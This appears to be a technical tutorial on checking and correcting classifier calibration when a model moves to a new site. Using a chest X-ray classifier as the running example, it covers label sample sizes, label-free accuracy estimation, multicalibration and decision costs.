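The data a team has from the place of use determines how much it can learn about a classifier's confidence scores before relying on them. With labelled cases, it can measure calibration directly, but the estimate is uncertain. If a hospital's classifier gets two of its 250 most confident scans wrong, the error rate in that sample is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%. With only unlabelled inputs, the team can see which scores the classifier will produce but not whether they are right. With neither, it can only study what happened when the classifier moved between earlier sites.

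### How many labels a check needs

Suppose that a classifier is right on 60 of 100 cases in a group. The 95% interval for its accuracy on such cases is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.6 ± 0.096

or about 10 percentage points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases. A calibration curve with 15 bins of 100 cases needs 1,500 labels. To look for errors that cancel within a bin, the team has to split each bin into at least two regions, so it needs 3,000. The bins should hold equal numbers of cases, as they did when Perez-Lebel and colleagues studied the cost of decisions in 2025. With bins of equal width, a confident network leaves most of the lower ones nearly empty.

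These 3,000 labels are enough only if the team already knows which regions to compare, such as X-rays from portable machines and X-rays from fixed ones. If the team has to find the regions with a decision tree, as it does for the grouping bound, it needs about 3,000 more labels to fit the tree.

A single bin still reveals only large differences, because the interval for the difference between two regions of 100 cases is about ±14 points. Two regions of equal size that differ by 14 points produce a grouping loss of 0.07², or about 0.005. Averaging the differences over all 15 bins narrows the interval to about ±3.5 points, so it can reveal a smaller difference if the classifier does worse on portable machines at every score.

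Testing many subgroups creates false alarms. With 20 subgroups and 95% intervals, an average of one will look miscalibrated even if none is. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the team has to widen each interval from ±10 to about ±15 points.

Very low error rates need a separate calculation. If a hospital wants to file scans automatically and be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of them are wrong, it needs about 300 labelled scans with confidence scores above the threshold, all classified correctly. If one is misclassified, it needs about 475 scans in total, and if two are, about 630.

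### What to do with fewer labels

A smaller sample can still answer a less detailed question. The margins below assume an accuracy of about 60%.

| Labels | What the team can estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Overall accuracy, to compare with mean confidence | ±10 points |
| 500 | Accuracy in five bins | ±10 points per bin |
| 500 | Accuracy in two known groups, over all scores | ±6 points per group |
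| 3,000 | Accuracy in two known groups within each of 15 bins | ±10 points per group and bin |

To compare two groups across all scores, the team should subtract the score from the outcome (1 or 0) in each case, then average the differences within each group. Otherwise, a group may look worse only because its cases are harder and have lower scores. The average can still hide miscalibration, because overconfidence at high scores can offset underconfidence at low ones.

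The team can also choose which cases to label. Suppose it will act on every score above 0.2, 10% of scores fall between 0.15 and 0.25, and about 20% of the cases in that range are positive. A random sample of 200 cases contains about 20 from the range, so the margin of error on the positive rate is ±18 points where the decision is hardest. If all 200 cases come from the range, the margin is ±5.5 points, but the team learns nothing about other scores. A mixture of random and targeted cases is therefore usually better. To calculate overall figures from the mixture, the team has to weight the cases to correct for the targeting.

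Having few labels also limits how flexible the recalibration method can be. A hundred labeled examples may be enough to fit a single temperature, but isotonic regression on so few will partly fit noise.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, consider a team that wants to use an X-ray classifier on images from a new hospital but can't afford to label them. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on the new images, which is correct if the scores are calibrated there. Guillory and colleagues instead propose the difference of confidences method, which subtracts the drop in average confidence between familiar and new data from the accuracy on familiar data. This corrects for any overconfidence already present on the familiar data.

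A third method, average thresholded confidence, comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It has two steps:

1. On labelled familiar data, find the threshold t at which the share of scores below t equals the error rate.
2. On the new data, take the share of scores below t as the estimated error rate.

Suppose that a classifier is right on 80% of 1,000 familiar images, and that its scores are distributed as follows.

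| Range of scores | Mean score in the range | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 0.98 | 500 | 350 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.90 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.80 | 100 | 130 |
| below 0.75 | 0.65 | 200 | 320 |

The error rate on familiar images is 20%, and 20% of their scores are below 0.75, so the threshold t is 0.75. On the new images, 32% of scores are below 0.75, so the estimated accuracy is 68%. Average confidence is 88% on the familiar images and 83.5% on the new ones. The first method therefore gives an estimated accuracy of 83.5%. The difference of confidences method subtracts the 4.5-point drop in confidence from the 80% accuracy on familiar images, which gives 75.5%.

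Some right answers will fall below the 0.75 threshold and some wrong answers will fall above it. The method works as long as these two groups are equal in size on the new data, as they were on the familiar data.

The ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so an estimate of accuracy also gives a lower bound on the ECE. If the estimate of 68% is right, the ECE on the new images is at least 15.5%. A team could raise the temperature until average confidence falls to 68%, but this would not correct overconfidence on some images that is offset by underconfidence on others.

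### How large the errors are

Guillory and colleagues tested ways to predict accuracy for 12 kinds of ImageNet network on six naturally shifted sets of images. Assuming that accuracy stays the same gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 9.2 points, and using the difference of confidences directly gave 7.2. Predicting the accuracy loss from the difference of confidences, with a line fitted on artificially corrupted images, reduced the error to 5.0 points.

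They also tried statistical measures of how far the new images lie from the familiar ones in the network's feature space. On unfamiliar kinds of artificial corruption, one of these measures, the Fréchet distance, predicted accuracy as well as the difference of confidences did. On the natural shifts, none of them beat average confidence. A team that validates its monitoring only on blurred and noisy copies of its own images could easily choose a method that fails on images from another hospital.

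Garg and colleagues first applied temperature scaling on familiar data, then compared the methods on more kinds of data. The table gives each method's average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points. The method in the last column applies a threshold to entropy instead of the highest class probability.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Thresholded entropy |
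|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Living17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

The thresholded methods are the most accurate in every row, but their errors of 11 to 20 points on new subpopulations are too large for most decisions. A new hospital may also have new subpopulations, such as patients with a form of the disease absent from the training data, and users cannot tell from the estimate that it has become less reliable.

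Another method trains two networks and uses their disagreement rate as the estimated error rate. On the Amazon reviews, this estimate was off by 17.9 points, while average confidence was off by only 2.4. The two networks were fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, and the disagreement rate doesn't count mistakes that both copies make in the same way.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined from labelled familiar data and unlabelled new data only if the assumptions about the shift also determine Q on the new data. Their example compares covariate shift with label shift. A simpler version uses X-rays whose only visible feature is a shadow.

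At the old hospital, half the patients are ill. The shadow appears on 90% of ill patients' X-rays and 30% of healthy patients' X-rays. The classifier calls a patient ill if there is a shadow, and it is right 80% of the time. At the new hospital, the share of X-rays with a shadow is 42% instead of 60%. Two explanations fit this equally well:

| At the new hospital | Covariate shift | Label shift |
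|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 39% | 20% |
| Patients with a shadow who are ill | 75% | 43% |
| Patients without a shadow who are ill | 12.5% | 3% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 82% | 74% |

Under covariate shift, a patient with a shadow is as likely to be ill as before, but fewer patients have one. Under label shift, illness is rarer. A score of 0.75 for a patient with a shadow is calibrated in the first case and far too high in the second. The unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only them and the old data gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong in at least one.

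If the team knows which of the two shifts has happened, it can calculate the answer by reweighting the old labelled cases. It weights each case by how much more common its input is at the new hospital for covariate shift, or by how much more common its class is there for label shift. A few hundred labels are often easier to get than good evidence for either assumption, and in this example they would quickly distinguish an illness rate of 39% from one of 20%.

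Garg and colleagues show that average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy exactly in a simple model where a classifier relies on one genuine cue and one misleading cue, and only the misleading cue's reliability changes. If the genuine cue also weakens, the method can overestimate accuracy.

### Using several earlier sites

A vendor that has installed a classifier at several hospitals can estimate how well calibrated it will be at the next one without any data from there. The most direct test is to recalibrate on all hospitals but one, measure calibration at the remaining hospital, and repeat this for each. Even if a sixth hospital is drawn from the same population as the first five, it has a one in six chance of having worse calibration than all of them, so the worst result from the test is not a safe limit on the error there.

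When data come from several hospitals, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, ask for calibration at every hospital separately, which is stricter than calibration on the pooled data. They describe patients who all get a score of 0.9, of whom 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. If both hospitals contribute equally, the score looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. The difference between hospitals suggests that the score uses something whose relation to illness varies between them, such as marks that technicians leave on X-rays.

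Wald and colleagues prove that calibration across multiple hospitals can be enough to stop a classifier from using misleading features. In one version of their model, the inputs follow normal distributions and the classifier is linear. With d misleading features, a classifier calibrated at more than 2d sufficiently different hospitals gives those features zero weight and stays calibrated at any new hospital that fits the model. Ten misleading features would require at least 21 hospitals. Real images and networks don't satisfy these conditions, and they present the theorem as motivation for their methods rather than as a justification.

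Experiments on tissue images tested two main ways to bring a network closer to calibration at every hospital. One fits a single isotonic regression that minimises the Brier score at the hospital where that score is worst. The other trains the network's top layers further, with a penalty for calibration error at each hospital. For an ordinarily trained network, accuracy at an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 71.2% with the isotonic regression and to 75.8% with the extra training. Recalibration can change accuracy here because it moves some scores across the 0.5 threshold.

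The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Isotonic regression on the pooled data also reached 71.2%, so the worst-hospital criterion added nothing in this test. Each figure is an average of four training runs, and the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 14.4 points for the original network and 4.9 after the extra training. The 9-point difference therefore has a standard error of about 8 points. Results varied less on satellite images, where accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%, with standard deviations below 2 points.

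### A temperature for each image

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, use the differences between sites to choose a temperature for each image:

1. Fit a separate temperature at each site.
2. Give every image the temperature of its site, and fit a linear regression that predicts this temperature from the network's last-layer features.
3. For a new image, predict a temperature from its features and apply it.

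The user doesn't need to know which site a new image resembles. The table gives the average ECE on new sites, in percent. For ImageNet, a "site" is one kind of corruption at one strength.

| Data and network | Unadjusted | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Corrupted ImageNet, ViT-Base | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Microscope images of cells, ResNet-50 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
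| Photographs of landmarks, ResNet-50 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The result on cell images is the most impressive, because Yu and colleagues fitted the method on four experiments and tested it on 14 others. In the ImageNet test, they fitted it on clean images and on corruptions at strengths 1 and 5, so the new strengths, 2 to 4, lay between those used for fitting. In each of the three collections, a single temperature was slightly better on some individual sites.

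Average confidence after this adjustment also predicts accuracy at the new site without labels from that site. On the cell images, these predictions were off by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 13.7 after ordinary temperature scaling.

Yu and colleagues' theoretical limit on the error is small only if the new site resembles a mixture of the old ones. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* calls the need for several sites that reliably capture later shifts "a highly impractical assumption". That criticism is fair for a hospital with only its own data, but less so for a vendor with labelled images from 20 hospitals.

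### Calibration in many overlapping groups

Hospitals are only one way to divide patients. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group of a large collection. The groups may overlap, so one patient can count among the women, the patients over 70 and the patients X-rayed on a portable machine. For each group G and score s, apart from small exceptions, the requirement is

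|E[Q | S = s, X in G] − s| ≤ α

where α is the error the team will tolerate. The original aim was fairness. A lender could give everyone in a disadvantaged group the group's average probability of repaying a loan, which would be calibrated for the group but would hurt those members who are likely to repay. If the collection includes a group that identifies those members, multicalibration rules this out.

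The algorithm starts from any set of predictions and looks for a group and a score at which the predictions are off by more than α on average. It shifts those predictions towards the observed frequency and repeats the search until it finds no more errors this large. Shifting a subset of predictions by its average error δ lowers the expected Brier score on that subset by δ², so in principle the corrections make the predictions more accurate.

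With real data, the corrections need enough labels in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest upper bound on the number of labels grows with log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶), where α is the allowed calibration error and γ is the share of the population in the smallest group. They also prove a tighter bound. The simplest one is far too loose for planning, but it shows that adding groups raises the number of labels needed much less than adding small groups or reducing the allowed error does.

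### What multicalibration guarantees under covariate shift

The formula for the calibrated score given earlier shows which shifts a multicalibrated classifier can withstand. Let w(x) again be the factor by which an input becomes more or less common within its level set. After a covariate shift,

C_new(s) − s = E[w(X)(Q − s) | S = s]

Suppose that w depends only on group membership, so that w(x) is a sum of non-negative numbers a_G over the groups G that contain x. Then the right-hand side becomes

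Σ a_G × P(X in G | S = s) × (E[Q | S = s, X in G] − s)

Multicalibration limits the size of each bracket to α. The weights on the brackets add up to 1 because w averages to 1 within the level set, so the new calibration error at score s is also at most α. The team doesn't have to know in advance which groups will grow. Wald and colleagues note the special case that a classifier calibrated at each of several hospitals is also calibrated on any mixture of their patients.

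The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. Suppose a classifier gives four equally large groups a score of 0.5, and their true rates of illness are as follows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 30% | 70% |
| 70 or younger | 70% | 30% |

Among patients with this score, 50% of women, men, older patients and younger patients are ill, so the classifier is calibrated in all four groups. If 70% of a new hospital's patients are older women and 10% belong to each of the other combinations of sex and age, 38% of its patients with this score are ill. Checking calibration for each combination as well would have revealed the problem, but those groups would have been smaller.

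Calibration within groups, however the groups are chosen, does not guarantee calibration when Q itself changes or when inputs appear that never occurred before. In the shadow example, a classifier calibrated separately for patients with and without a shadow would stay calibrated under the covariate shift but not under the label shift.

### Which errors cost something

A calibration error matters only if it leads to a wrong decision. Suppose that a hospital uses a classifier to decide which chest X-rays a radiologist should read urgently. An unnecessary urgent reading costs 1 unit, and leaving a diseased patient in the routine queue costs 4. Reading an X-ray urgently is then the better choice if the probability of disease is at least

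t = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

In the notation of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, the scale U is the sum of the two costs, here 5. They show that miscalibration costs U × |C − t| per case if S and C lie on opposite sides of t, and nothing otherwise. After recalibration, the grouping loss G can still cause mistakes. Their lower limit for this cost appeared earlier, and the upper limit is

½ × U × (√(G + (C − t)²) − |C − t|)

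The table applies these formulas to invented results for 1,000 X-rays at a new hospital. The costs are totals for each row.

| Score S | X-rays | Diseased (C) | Grouping loss G | Cost of miscalibration | Cost of grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 8% | 0.001 | 0 | 0 to 6.1 |
| 0.12 | 100 | 22% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 2.2 to 30.7 |
| 0.18 | 150 | 35% | 0.01 | 112.5 | 0 to 11.4 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 70% | 0.02 | 0 | 0 to 7.4 |

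The largest calibration error, 20 points at a score of 0.90, adds no loss because those patients should be read urgently whether their probability is 0.90 or 0.70. The 17-point error at a score of 0.18 sends 150 patients to the wrong queue, which adds 112.5 units of loss. Recalibration would reduce the total loss by 122.5 units. Lowering the threshold on the original score from 0.2 to 0.1 would produce the same decisions and the same reduction. A threshold change can replace recalibration in this way whenever C rises with S.

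After recalibration, grouping loss would still account for between 2.2 and 55.6 units, and more than half of the upper limit comes from the row where C is 22%. Near the threshold, even moderate variation in Q puts some patients on the wrong side of it. In this example, recalibration should come first, and further work on the model is worthwhile mainly if it distinguishes among the patients who score 0.12.

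Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this reasoning on six pre-trained text classifiers and 14 collections of posts labelled for hate speech, with 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. The estimated cost of miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved the decisions, while the ECE and similar measures predicted the improvement poorly. The estimated cost of grouping loss explained about half of the variation in the additional improvement that more extensive methods gave over recalibration, while the usual measures explained at most a tenth.

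More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Fine-tuning the last layer or training a second model on top of the first did better, but the second model could take ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Another option requires less computation. It replaces each score with the frequency of positives among labelled cases in the same bin and region, using the regions from the estimate of grouping loss. This improved decisions less than fine-tuning did.

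### A chest X-ray classifier at a new hospital

The following procedure applies these checks to the X-ray classifier above, which separates diseased patients from healthy ones.

1. **Fix the decision.** The hospital agrees on the costs of 1 and 4 before anyone sees results, which sets the threshold at 0.2. If radiologists can read only a fixed number of X-rays urgently each day, the ranking of the scores matters more than the threshold, and the team should look at the risk-coverage curve instead.

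2. **Compare the labels.** Two radiologists label a few hundred of the new X-rays by the rules behind the training data and again by the hospital's own. If healed fractures count as disease under one set of rules but not the other, the team should retrain on the new definition before it measures anything else.

3. **Run the classifier silently.** For a month, the classifier scores every X-ray, but nobody uses the scores. The team checks that the software resizes and crops the images as it did in training, compares the scores from each machine, and calculates average thresholded confidence. A large predicted drop in accuracy is a reason to stop and look for the cause. No predicted drop is not a reason to skip the labels.

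4. **Collect labels.** The team draws 4,000 X-rays at random, one per patient, and radiologists label them without seeing the scores. The sample has to include X-rays with low scores, since otherwise the hospital would never find the diseased patients the classifier misses. The team sets aside 1,000 labels for recalibration and 3,000 for testing. If it can afford only 500, it takes half of them from scores near 0.2 and uses a single temperature.

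5. **Recalibrate and draw the curve.** On the 1,000 labels, the team fits the recalibration. On the other 3,000, it compares the new scores with the observed frequencies and calculates the costs for each range of scores. In the example, this should recover most of the 122.5 units.

6. **Test the groups named in advance.** These might be portable and fixed machines, older and younger patients, and patients with and without a chest tube. With 3,000 labels, the team can compare two large groups at each score, but it may need extra labels for patients with a tube. It then looks for unnamed groups with a decision tree, fitted on half of the test labels, and accepts that the smaller half gives wider intervals.

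7. **Decide whether the model needs more work.** If the remaining cost is small and no group near the threshold is badly off, the team can use the recalibrated scores. If portable X-rays with a recalibrated score of 0.22 show disease in only 10% of cases, it can recalibrate them separately or fine-tune the last layer. Either change requires a test on labels that played no part in finding the problem.

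8. **Keep labelling after the start.** If radiologists label 100 random X-rays a month from both queues, the hospital can estimate an illness rate near 20% to within 8 points each month and about 2 points over a year. Frequent testing brings back the problem of false alarms. A hospital that runs an independent test at the 5% level every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), which concerns alarms of this kind, cites work on confidence sequences, a type of interval that stays valid however often the hospital looks at the data.
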